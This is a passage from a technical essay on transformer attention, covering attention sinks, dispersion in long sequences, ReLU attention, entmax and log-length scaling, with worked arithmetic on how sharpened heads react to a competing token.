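3. The start token has no content to report, so its value can safely be zero. It is the only place where the weight can go.

With more layers, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position. In Ran-Milo's experiments on sequences of 16 tokens, every head of a two-layer model formed a sink, but one head in a four-layer model did not.

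The argument extends to any method whose weights sum to at least some positive constant and in which adding a token never raises an existing weight. Entmax meets both conditions, so it should need a sink too. Log-length scaling breaks the second condition because a longer sequence also raises the multiplier, so the extension does not cover it directly.

Dispersion also affects sinks. If a sink's logit is 10 higher than every other token's, the sink gets 0.996 of the weight among 100 tokens but only 0.69 among 10,000. In a long text, a head that should be idle can therefore start passing on an average of irrelevant tokens.

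If attention weights don't have to sum to one, a head can give little or no weight to every token. Ran-Milo constructs a head that solves the task exactly with no weight on the start token. It uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator also lets a head's total weight approach zero.

Because ReLU attention doesn't require the weights to sum to 1, a replacement token that scores above zero adds its value to the output without reducing the target's weight. However, dividing by the length makes the target's weight shrink in longer sequences, as it can with softmax. A target with a score of 5 among 10,000 tokens gets a weight of only 0.0005. Without that division, the output can grow with the number of tokens that score above zero.

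### Sharper attention reacts more to changed tokens

A rival can capture a sharp head's attention but barely affects a dispersed head, so a remedy that sharpens attention also makes the head more vulnerable to rivals. We can see this in the earlier example, with a margin of 5, 10,000 tokens and s = 0.43, by replacing one bystander with a token that has the same score as the target.

| | Target's weight before | With a tied rival | With a rival 0.5 ahead |
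|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.0146 | 0.0144 | 0.0143 |
| Log-length scaling | 0.99997 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Under log-length scaling, the rival gets half of the attention, or most of it if its score is slightly higher than the target's. The problem grows with length, because a rival that scores h higher than the target gets n^(sh) times its weight. For h = 0.5, that ratio is 7 at 10,000 tokens and 19 at a million, while under ordinary softmax it is 1.6 at every length.

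Such a strong reaction is useful if the new token is a syntax error that the model should report, but not if it is a second, contradictory answer. Nakanishi hid only one number in each test text, so the tests measure the benefit of sharper attention but not this drawback.

With entmax, a head's output does not change at all if the old token and its replacement both score below the cut-off. This protects the head against irrelevant edits, but important edits also have no effect if both tokens score too low.

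Pasten and colleagues saw greater sensitivity when they added log-length scaling to existing models, which fits this arithmetic. However, their default value of s was 1, which multiplies the scores by more than 5 for a run of 190 zeros, and the models had not learned to work with such large scores. Some of the changed answers may therefore show damage to the model rather than better detection of changed digits. Training models with the scaling from the start would separate the two explanations.

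### Where a logarithm cannot help

Log-length scaling works only if the margin does not shrink much as the sequence grows. The hand-built letter head without rotation has a constant margin of 0.29 for eight letters, so any s above 3.4 keeps its attention on a single matching pair.

The hand-built number head has no such margin, because its margin falls at least as fast as 1/n². Multiplying the margin by s·ln n gives a product that falls at least as fast as (ln n)/n², so it still goes to zero for any fixed s. For a target at one end of the sequence, this head needs a multiplier of at least 1,100 at 100 tokens and 110,000 at 1,000 tokens to keep 0.9 of its weight there. The logarithm grows only from 4.6 to 6.9 over that range, so s would have to rise from about 240 to 16,000.

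This is a deduction from the bound for a single RoPE frequency, not an experimental result. The formula of Bruno and colleagues supports it, since keys on a circle correspond to d = 2 and require a multiplier that grows like n². Entmax doesn't avoid the problem. With α = 1.5, the target receives all the weight only if the scaled margin reaches 2, which also requires a multiplier proportional to n².

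Heads that combine many frequencies, like those Singh and colleagues trained, can avoid this limit because their margins need not shrink with length. With a large enough s, such a head could keep its attention on the right position in much longer sequences.
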